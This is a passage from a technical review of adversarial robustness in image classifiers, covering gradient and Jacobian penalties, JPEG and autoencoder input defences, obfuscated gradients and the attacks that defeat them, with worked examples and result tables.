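where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the running example the input gradient has an L2 norm of 0.616, so the penalty is 0.616² ≈ 0.380 and the total loss is 0.313 + 0.380λ.

### How double backpropagation works

Training needs the derivative of this total with respect to the weights, and the penalty is itself made from a derivative. In a network with one hidden layer, the input gradient is W₁ᵀ[m ⊙ W₂ᵀ(p − y)]. The matrices W₁ and W₂ appear in this formula directly, but they also determine the probabilities p in the forward pass. To account for both effects, double backpropagation treats the forward and backward passes as one network of twice the depth and backpropagates through all of it. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, separates the computation into four passes:

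1. The forward pass computes the loss.
2. The backward pass computes the input gradient, which gives the penalty.
3. A third pass differentiates the backward pass. Because the backward pass runs from output to input, this one runs from input to output.
4. A fourth pass differentiates the forward pass, from output to input, and completes the derivatives for the weights.

For a network with L layers, Etmann counts 4L − 1 large linear operations per training step with the penalty, compared with 2L − 1 without it. With ten layers this is 39 against 19, so the penalty roughly doubles the computation in each step. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, extended the method to other functions of the Jacobian, and their extra passes also take about as much computation as the normal ones.

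In the running example the penalty is (1 − p)²‖w‖₂², and its derivative with respect to the weights is

2(1 − p)²w − 2p(1 − p)²‖w‖₂²x ≈ (0.012, −0.256, −0.150, −0.500).

Gradient descent moves against this vector. The part proportional to w makes the classifier less sensitive by shrinking the weights, while the part proportional to x shrinks 1 − p by raising the logit, which makes the classifier more confident. The second effect dominates here. A step on the penalty alone would change the fourth weight most, raising it from zero, so the classifier would start to depend on an input it had ignored. This is a weakness of penalising the loss gradient, and several later authors tried to avoid it.

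In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, so the penalty is a discontinuous function of the weights. Etmann argues that this does little harm in practice because averaging over a batch of examples smooths out the jumps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) still uses double backpropagation to stop a model relying on shortcuts. It points out that a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's output sends no training signal to the biases (the constants added to each unit's sum). The biases affect that gradient only by switching units on and off.

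Drucker and Le Cun had to derive the formulas by hand and tested networks with at most two hidden layers. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) repeated the test with modern software in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*. On 2,000 MNIST digits, the penalty raised accuracy from 97.29% to 97.98% in a network that already used dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting. On all of CIFAR-10, with the usual random shifts and flips of the images, the best setting raised accuracy from 93.71% to 94.14%, though they trained only one network per setting. The penalty therefore seems to improve accuracy, as originally intended, but the gain is small when data are plentiful.

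### Random noise, adversarial noise and penalties

Another way to make a network less sensitive is to add random noise to its inputs during training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this amounts to a gradient penalty when the noise is small. Suppose that each input value receives independent noise with mean zero and variance η², and that the loss is half the squared difference between the output f(x) and a target t. Expanding f around x gives three contributions to the average loss:

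- The terms proportional to the noise average to zero.
- The squares of those terms leave (η²/2) Σ(∂f/∂xᵢ)².
- The curvature of f leaves a term that multiplies it by the error f(x) − t.

The curvature term has no lower bound, which would make it unusable as a penalty, but Bishop showed that it can be dropped. At the minimum, f(x) is almost exactly the average target for that input, so the errors cancel and only the squared first derivatives remain. The argument assumes small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. The resulting penalty applies to the derivatives of the outputs, whereas Drucker and Le Cun's applies to the derivative of the loss.

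Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the corresponding result for adversarial noise. Suppose that half of the training loss comes from the original inputs and half from inputs that an attacker has changed by ε in the worst first-order direction. The average is

½L + ½(L + ε‖∇ₓL‖\*) = L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. To first order, then, training on FGSM examples is the same as penalising the L1 norm of the input gradient. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, reached the same conclusion and identified the penalty with total variation, a measure of roughness from image processing.

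The penalty is proportional to η² for random noise but to ε for adversarial noise, so the adversarial penalty is much larger when η and ε are both small. In the running example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.005, whereas FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises it by 0.107. Training with random noise is therefore a weak substitute for training on attacks of similar size.

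### The penalty as a defence

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation against adversarial examples. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, street-view photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). They compared the penalty with no defence, defensive distillation, and adversarial training, which used FGSM with ε = 0.3 to generate new adversarial examples at each training step. They chose λ for accuracy on FGSM examples made on other networks, as long as the network kept at least 97% of its normal accuracy.

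The penalised networks held up well against examples transferred from the other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at perturbation sizes up to ε = 0.3, the size used in its training, and the penalty generally did better at larger ones. Combining the two gave the best results on SVHN. A training step took slightly more than twice as long as an ordinary one with the penalty, and about three times as long with adversarial training.

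Penalised networks did less well against white-box attacks. Examples made with a penalised network's own gradient fooled that network and all the others equally well, including the network with both defences. A penalised network would therefore make a good substitute for crafting transfer attacks. Since λ had been chosen on transferred examples, good results on such examples are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the weights.

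Ross and Doshi-Velez also suspected that the successful attacks on penalised networks were less serious, because the altered digits often looked like the digit the network predicted. They showed 30 altered images to each of 11 people and asked for the most plausible and second most plausible label. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time, and the SVHN images from repeated small gradient steps towards a chosen wrong digit.

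| Network under attack | MNIST: people chose the attacker's digit | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: people chose the attacker's digit | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if a participant listed the attacker's digit as plausible or found the image unrecognisable. The results were in the expected direction, but the study was a small pilot and did not include adversarial training. The differences in unreasonable mistakes between the penalised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the customary threshold of 0.05. The study still illustrates a difficulty in measuring robustness, since it is questionable to count the answer "8" as an error if an attack turns a 3 into something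 that people read as an 8.

### Penalising the Jacobian instead of the loss gradient

The loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Varga and colleagues point out that a penalty on this gradient vanishes as the network fits its training data, because p approaches y, whether or not J is small. They found that λ needed careful tuning for this reason. A penalty on J itself does not vanish in this way. When the weights in the running example grew tenfold, the loss gradient almost vanished, but the logit gradient grew with the weights.

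Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. They justified it with a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. To first order, the L2 distance to the boundary between the correct class c and another class k is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. That length is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm, so

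distance ≥ min over k ≠ c of (Z_c − Z_k) / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

The running example, written as a network with two logits, 1.0 and 0, has ‖J‖_F ≈ 2.29. The bound is 0.309, and the true L2 distance is 0.436.

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally and added the penalty only in a second phase. This gave better accuracy than using the penalty from the start, and it also works for networks that are already trained. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards the nearest part of it. The table gives the average L2 size of the change that DeepFool needed, as a share of the image's L2 norm.

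| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST change needed | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

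The Jacobian penalty clearly beat the loss-gradient penalty here and under FGSM. Under an attack that changes one pixel at a time, it did better on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST. Its lead over adversarial training is less informative, because the comparison used Goodfellow and colleagues' original method rather than the much stronger PGD training that Mądry and colleagues had published the year before, and none of the three attacks was PGD.

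Because a Jacobian has one row per class, Etmann finds that the penalty multiplies the computation needed for double backpropagation by the number of classes. For ReLU networks, reordering the operations reduces this by about a third. Varga and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. It multiplies the logits by random numbers with mean zero and variance one, adds them up, and penalises the squared L2 norm of the sum's gradient. On average this equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and it requires only one gradient regardless of the number of classes. On 2,000 MNIST digits, this method's accuracy was 97.79%, compared with 97.76% for the full computation.

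These penalties act only at the training points, so a network could become flat there and stay steep everywhere else. Varga and colleagues tested for this by fitting a network to 100 noisy points from a sine curve. The penalty smoothed the whole fitted curve, even though a separate test showed that the network could represent a staircase that is flat at every training point. However, this problem has only one input, and the image networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained did become steeper away from the training data.

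Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the L1 norm of every output's gradient, the norm that matches an L∞ attacker. They attacked three MNIST networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled each network's accuracy under attack, but only to 45%, 6% and 30%, which they called clearly insufficient. Adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results. For a fully connected network, it raised accuracy under attack from 95.5% to 97.3% at λ = 50 but lowered it to 94.7% at λ = 1,000.

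### A lower bound on the adversarial distance

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what a network needs besides small gradients. They used a loss ℓ that shows directly whether the answer is right: the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It is negative while the network is correct, and an attack succeeds when it reaches ℓ₀ = 0. For any change v of size at most ε,

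ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε).

The term ω(ε) is the linearisation error, the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its first-order prediction, over all inputs and all changes up to size ε. If the right-hand side stays below ℓ₀, no change of size ε can fool the network. Rearranging gives the condition

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* ≥ ε.

A network is therefore robust at x if the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is large, the gradient is small and the linearisation error is small. In the running example, we can use the negative of the logit as ℓ. The gap is then 1.0, the L1 norm of the gradient is 3.5, and the linearisation error ω is zero because the logit is linear. The condition holds up to ε = 1.0/3.5 ≈ 0.286, which is the true L∞ distance.

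Small gradients are not enough by themselves, partly because the gap may shrink along with them. Dividing the example's weights by 10 makes both the gap and the gradients ten times smaller, which leaves the distance unchanged. Finlay and Oberman note that one form of defensive distillation has this effect, because it pushes the probabilities of all classes towards the same value.

The other reason is that the slope may change nearby. Suppose the example also has a hidden ReLU unit that subtracts 10 · max(0, 0.45 − x₁) from the logit. The unit is inactive at x₁ = 0.5, so the gap and the gradient are unchanged, and the first-order estimate of the distance is still 0.286. But an attacker who lowers x₁ past 0.45 activates the unit, and the label flips at ε ≈ 0.111. The condition accounts for this through the linearisation error, which can reach 10ε in this network. The condition is then (1 −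 10ε)/3.5 ≥ ε, which holds up to ε ≈ 0.074. The guarantee is correct but cautious, because ω is the worst error over all inputs.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for large networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated the maximum error by sampling the error on batches of data and fitting an extreme value distribution, so in practice their bound is a heuristic, and it failed on some images. For their most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the bound gave a maximum error rate of 55.30% at ε = 8/255, but their attacks reached 58.69%.

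### From adversarial training to a squared penalty

Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst change within a fixed distance. To first order, a hard limit of δ adds δ‖∇ₓℓ‖\* to the loss, which is a penalty on the norm without the square. Finlay and Oberman objected that a hard limit can miss an attack that would succeed just beyond it. They let the attacker choose a change of any size but charged a quadratic cost for it, so that the attacker maximises

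ℓ(x + v) − ‖v‖²/(2δ).

Suppose that the curvature of the loss is at most C in every direction. Writing s for the size of the change and g for ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖\*, the attacker can gain at most

sg + Cs²/2 − s²/(2δ).

If δC < 1, this is largest at s = δg/(1 − δC), where it equals (λ/2)g² with λ = δ/(1 − δC). The loss after attack is therefore at most

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖\*²,

and a trainer who minimises this expression minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss. In practice the trainer simply picks λ and needs to know neither δ nor C. The derivation requires a loss and a network that are twice differentiable. ReLU networks are not, although Finlay and Oberman used them in their experiments, so for those networks the argument motivates the penalty without proving that it works.

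### A penalty from finite differences

Double backpropagation was too slow for Finlay and Oberman's largest networks. They replaced it with a finite difference in one well-chosen direction:

1. Compute the input gradient g with an ordinary backward pass.
2. Divide g by its length to get a direction d, and treat d as a constant from here on.
3. Move the input a short distance h along d, to x + hd. They used h = 0.01.
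4. Compute the loss at both points and use ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)² as the penalty.
5. Differentiate the loss plus λ times this penalty with respect to the weights, in an ordinary backward pass.

Because d is a constant, the method never differentiates a gradient. In the running example it gives a penalty of 0.386, close to the exact 0.380. The excess comes from the curvature of the loss, and Finlay and Oberman regard it as useful because reducing the finite difference also reduces the linearisation error over the distance h. To defend against L∞ attacks, they set d to the signs of the gradient divided by √n, where n is the number of input values, which makes the penalty approximately proportional to the squared L1 norm of the gradient. Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks sized for CIFAR-10.

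### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman compared the penalty with adversarial training that used seven PGD steps. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack and two others, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. They used several attacks to guard against gradient masking. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10 for L∞ attacks.

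| Training | Error without attack | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |

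At the smaller budget, the penalty came within two percentage points of adversarial training in less than half the time. At 8/255, the best penalised network had an error rate of 58.69%, compared with 46.02% for the best adversarially trained one. Finlay and Oberman's text gives adversarial training an advantage of about 5% at both budgets, but the difference here is nearly 13 points. It is close to 5 only when the penalised network is compared with the one adversarially trained for the smaller budget. That network also had a lower error rate than the strongly penalised one in every column, so on these figures the penalty's only advantage over it was speed. The penalised network did keep much more of its accuracy on unaltered images than the network adversarially trained at 8/255.

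The penalty did better under L2 attacks. With a squared L2 penalty and λ = 1, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network and 0.12 without a defence. But the adversarial training had used L∞ attacks, and the penalised network misclassified 20.31% of unaltered images. Both methods reduced the average L2 norm of the gradient of ℓ by a similar amount, from 3.05 without a defence to 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.35 with the penalty.

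Finlay and Oberman also measured certified error, the share of images without a proof of robustness, using a method that averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Given Bishop's result, they expected a squared gradient penalty to do about as well as training with random noise. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the certified error was 63% with the penalty, 57% for an earlier network trained with noise, and 43% for one that combined noise with adversarial training.

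On ImageNet they trained a standard 50-layer network with a squared L2 penalty. In the error rates below, a prediction is wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's top five.

| Training | Error without attack | L∞ error at 2/255 | L∞ error at 8/255 | Average L2 change needed | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.94% | 90.21% | 98.94% | 0.55 | 20.30 |
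| Squared L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66% | 70.56% | 97.53% | 1.14 | 32.60 |
| Squared L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26% | 52.79% | 95.93% | 1.75 | 33.87 |

The stronger penalty tripled the L2 change an attacker needed and increased training time by about two-thirds on four consumer graphics cards. It gave almost no protection against L∞ attacks at 8/255, but it was an L2 penalty, and the dual-norm rule prescribes a different one for those attacks. Finlay and Oberman lacked the computing power to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet for comparison, which had taken earlier groups more than a week on dozens or hundreds of processors.

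By 2019 gradient penalties had a clear derivation and required modest computation, but researchers considered them weaker than adversarial training. Finlay and colleagues called adversarial training the most effective way to improve robustness, and Finlay and Oberman acknowledged that, before their own work, penalties had not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 results narrowed the gap for small perturbations but left it wide at 8/255. An explanation for the gap that pointed to the networks' activation functions came only in 2024.

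## Lossy compression as a defence and the false security of hidden gradients, from 2016

Gradient penalties and adversarial training change the network. From 2016, researchers also tried cleaning the network's input instead, often by compressing each image with JPEG before classifying it. This takes little computation and works with any image classifier. It stopped many attacks designed without the compression in mind, but most of the protection disappeared once attackers took it into account.

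### Why rounding can erase an attack

Lossy compression rounds numbers, which erases any change too small to move a number to a different rounded value. Suppose we round every input of the running example to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying it. The original input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9) becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0), and the logit happens to stay at 1.0. FGSM with ε = 0.1 produces (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9), which rounds to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 1.0). The logit is now 0.875, compared with 0.65 without rounding.

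Rounding erases the changes to the first two inputs but enlarges the change to the third from 0.1 to 0.25, because 0.4 is close to the point where rounding switches to a lower value. For ε = 0.4, rounding makes the attack slightly more effective. The altered input (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.9) rounds to (0, 0.5, 0, 1.0), and the logit falls to −0.5 instead of −0.4.

JPEG rounds an image's DCT coefficients to multiples of a step size. The usual quantisation tables have larger steps for finer patterns, which people see less well, so JPEG is most likely to erase an attack made of fine, high-frequency noise.

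### JPEG against attackers who do not expect it

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that almost all image datasets consist of JPEG files. They suggested that an attack moves an image away from the kind that JPEG produces, and that recompression might move it back. They applied FGSM to the ImageNet validation images, recompressed the results at JPEG quality 75 (on a scale up to 100) and classified them with OverFeat, a convolutional network that was right on 58% of the original images.

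| FGSM budget | Accuracy without recompression | Accuracy after recompression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG recompression recovered most of the accuracy lost to the smallest adversarial perturbations but little of that lost to larger ones, although even the largest were barely visible. To test whether any change of the same size would help, Dziugaite and Roy's team randomly shuffled JPEG's changes to each attacked image among its pixels. Accuracy at the smallest perturbation size fell to 7%, so the benefit depends on the structure of JPEG's changes.

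In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, chosen at random so that an attacker could not predict the rounding. Four copies of the classifier, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then voted on the label. The researchers tested the defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a 50-layer network. The attacker knew the original network's weights but not the defence.

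| Defence | No attack | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 18.4% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8% | 74.4% | 74.4% | 55.2% | 45.1% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 55.8% |
| SHIELD | 72.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 65.6% | 59.3% |

The near-complete recovery from the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool is less impressive than it looks, because both attacks search for the smallest change that works. The altered images therefore tend to lie just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can push them back. Even JPEG at quality 100, its lightest compression setting, restored accuracy to 74.4%. Against the larger changes made by FGSM, stronger compression helped more but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. SHIELD improved this trade-off.

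Das and colleagues explain the effect by the tendency of attacks to add high frequencies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured the frequencies of FGSM changes in *Feature Distillation* and found them spread almost evenly over all 64 DCT coefficients. The two accounts are compatible, since JPEG can remove the high-frequency part of an evenly spread attack. But it leaves much of the low-frequency part, so Liu's team redesigned the quantisation table.

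They first calculated how large a quantization step would remove the attacker's change. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of the block's 64 samples. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at most 8, and an attacker who changes each sample by at most ε can change a coefficient by at most 8ε. A step above 16ε therefore rounds away the attacker's change if the coefficient was already a multiple of the step. For a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, the step must exceed about 20. The common budget of 8/255 would need a step above 128, which would also remove much of the image.

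Coefficients usually fall between multiples of the step, so a small attack can push some of them to a different rounded value, as happened to the third input of the running example. Feature Distillation avoids this by rounding with the same steps both when the camera stores the image and just before classification. The example's stored input would be (0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0). FGSM with ε = 0.1 would change it to (0.4, 0.35, 0.4, 1.0), and the second rounding would restore it exactly. The method works only if the attacker alters the image between the two roundings.

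To preserve accuracy, Liu and colleagues used a step of 20 for the 15 coefficients that vary most across ordinary images, and 30 for the rest. They argued from the chain rule that a frequency's influence on the output depends on both the pixel gradients and the size of its coefficient, but they built the table from the coefficients alone. They then attacked 100 images that MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly, using six methods that were not adapted to the defence. Average accuracy on the attacked images was 3.5% without a defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with one rounding and 91% with two. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 69.5% to 68.5%.

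### An autoencoder as a lossy identity

Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, described such defences as "lossy identities", functions that return nearly the same image but lose the attack. They replaced JPEG with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an image into an internal representation and whose decoder rebuilds the image from it. They first trained it to reproduce about 100 million photographs, then retrained only the decoder, using the gradients of the classifier to be protected, so that it would keep the details the classifier needs. The encoder therefore received no information about classes.

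An autoencoder is differentiable, so an attacker can compute input gradients through it, but these gradients differ from those of the classifier alone. Folz's team compared maps of gradient size for a 50-layer ImageNet classifier with and without the autoencoder in front of it. The similarity score was only 0.17, where 1 means the maps are identical. With the autoencoder, the gradients were largest along edges, which are hard for autoencoders to reproduce. The researchers concluded that these gradients described the structure of the image and had lost the class information that attackers need.

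The protected classifiers resisted FGSM, its iterated version and the Carlini and Wagner attack much better than unprotected ones, even though the attacker had full access to the autoencoder. But when Folz and colleagues computed the attacks on the classifier alone and passed the altered images through the autoencoder, the protection against FGSM and its iterated version disappeared. The autoencoder preserves what the classifier uses, including changes aimed at the classifier. Folz and colleagues called this scenario hypothetical, but anyone with the classifier's weights can carry it out by leaving the autoencoder out of the gradient computation. The Carlini and Wagner attack did less well this way, perhaps because its changes are fitted too closely to the classifier alone.

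### Hidden gradients and how to recover them

Rounding is the simplest cause of gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples without removing them. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient of anything computed from the rounded values is also zero almost everywhere. When the inputs in the running example are rounded, backpropagation returns a gradient of (0, 0, 0, 0). This gives FGSM and PGD no direction to follow, but the input (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.9) still flips the label. Rounding inside a quantised network can hide gradients in the same way.

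Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, and they distinguish three kinds, each with its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because a step is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient.
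- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop. The attacker uses a stand-in or rewrites the input as a function of other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves it unchanged.

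The remedy for shattered gradients, backward pass differentiable approximation, works as follows for a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f:

1. Run the forward pass as usual, including the real g.
2. Compute the gradient of f at the processed input g(x).
3. Treat g as the identity on the backward pass, so that this gradient serves as the gradient at x.
4. Take a small step, return to the allowed region and repeat.

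A defender needs g(x) to be close to x so that the classifier stays accurate on ordinary images. This closeness also makes the identity a good stand-in for g, so a lossy identity is especially vulnerable to this attack. In the running example, the classifier's gradient is the same at the rounded input as at the original. Four steps of 0.1 along the signs of this gradient reach (0.1, 0.6, 0, 0.9) and flip the label.

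Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass must still use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was then aimed at a different model.

They tested the defences from all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. The last column gives each defence's accuracy under their attacks.

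| Defence | How it works | Kind of obfuscation | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | JPEG, cropping, or rebuilding the image from patches | shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects attacks from distances to neighbouring examples | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
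| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units at random | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a similar generated one | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
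| Adversarial training with PGD | trains on adversarial examples | none | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples made on an earlier model | none | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because budgets and datasets differ. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The attack on JPEG compression replaced it with the identity function when computing gradients. Thermometer encoding had appeared to raise the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust because its designers had trained the network against a weak attack.

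Das's team described the backward-pass attack but did not test SHIELD against it, so their figures apply only to attackers who ignore the compression. Liu's team tested Feature Distillation against this attack, using a single rounding and a larger ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, which classified 78% of unaltered images correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the backward-pass attack |
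|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74% | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61% | 45% |
| Feature Distillation | 77% | 10% |
| Feature Distillation, triple steps | 74% | 60% |

The 60% is the best result, but it may overstate the robustness. Larger quantization steps change the image more, so the identity function approximates the compression less accurately and the attack is weaker. Liu's team ran 100 iterations, whereas Athalye's team used up to 10,000 when an attack needed them. More iterations or a smoother approximation of rounding might lower the figure.

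### Signs of masking and AutoAttack

Athalye's team listed five warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time, although such an attacker could replace the image altogether.
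- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

The DFKI autoencoder shows something close to the second sign, since FGSM worked better with gradients from the bare classifier than with gradients from the full system. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust, so Athalye's team recommend that researchers also design an attack for each new defence, using full knowledge of how it works.

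In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which standardises part of this checking by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, one maximising cross-entropy and the other aiming at particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, and the fourth is the gradient-free Square Attack. A defence that only hides its gradients should do much worse against Square Attack than against ordinary PGD. But AutoAttack is a fixed set, so it may miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find.

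### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

These tests apply to a June 2026 study, *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. The researchers trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a class, partly at random, and receives a reward if it is right. The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised training, and also combined each method with adversarial training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a six-layer convolutional network.

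| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| L2 PGD, budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| L2 PGD examples made on the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| L∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| AutoAttack's targeted PGD | 13.6% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
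| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning has an advantage of 51 percentage points under the L2 attack, but only about 2 under the L∞ attack and less than 1 under Square Attack. Two of the warning signs are present. First, a black-box attack was more effective than a white-box one. Examples transferred from the supervised network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while a direct attack reduced it only to 55.8%. Second, raising the L2 budget fourteenfold, from 0.5 to 7.0, lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 55.8%.

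The study's figures also show directly that the L2 attack missed adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so changing each by at most 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most (16/255)√3072 ≈ 3.48. Every example that the L∞ attack found at that budget was therefore also within an L2 budget of 3.5. Yet the L∞ attack reduced accuracy to 4.2%, while the L2 attack with a budget of 3.5 reduced it only to 65.5%.

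The researchers attribute the failure to unstable gradients. During the L2 attack, successive gradients of the supervised network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, meaning they pointed in similar directions. For the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. The researchers argue that the L∞ attack is less affected because it uses only the sign of each gradient component. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

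Their L2 attack may have been weak in general. An ordinary supervised ResNet-18, a deeper network, kept 46.1% accuracy against it at a budget of 7.0, whereas an average L2 change of only 0.12 was enough to make Finlay and Oberman's undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify an image.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is more promising, because it kept a lead of about 13 points over the supervised network under L∞ PGD, AutoAttack's targeted PGD and Square Attack. But that network had trained only on FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255. Its 25.1% accuracy at 8/255 is well below the 47% that Athalye's team measured for PGD training, though on a different network. The study therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would improve on strong adversarial training. Reinforcement learning also took about 300 minutes, compared with 20 for supervised training.

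### Protecting photographs by optimising through JPEG

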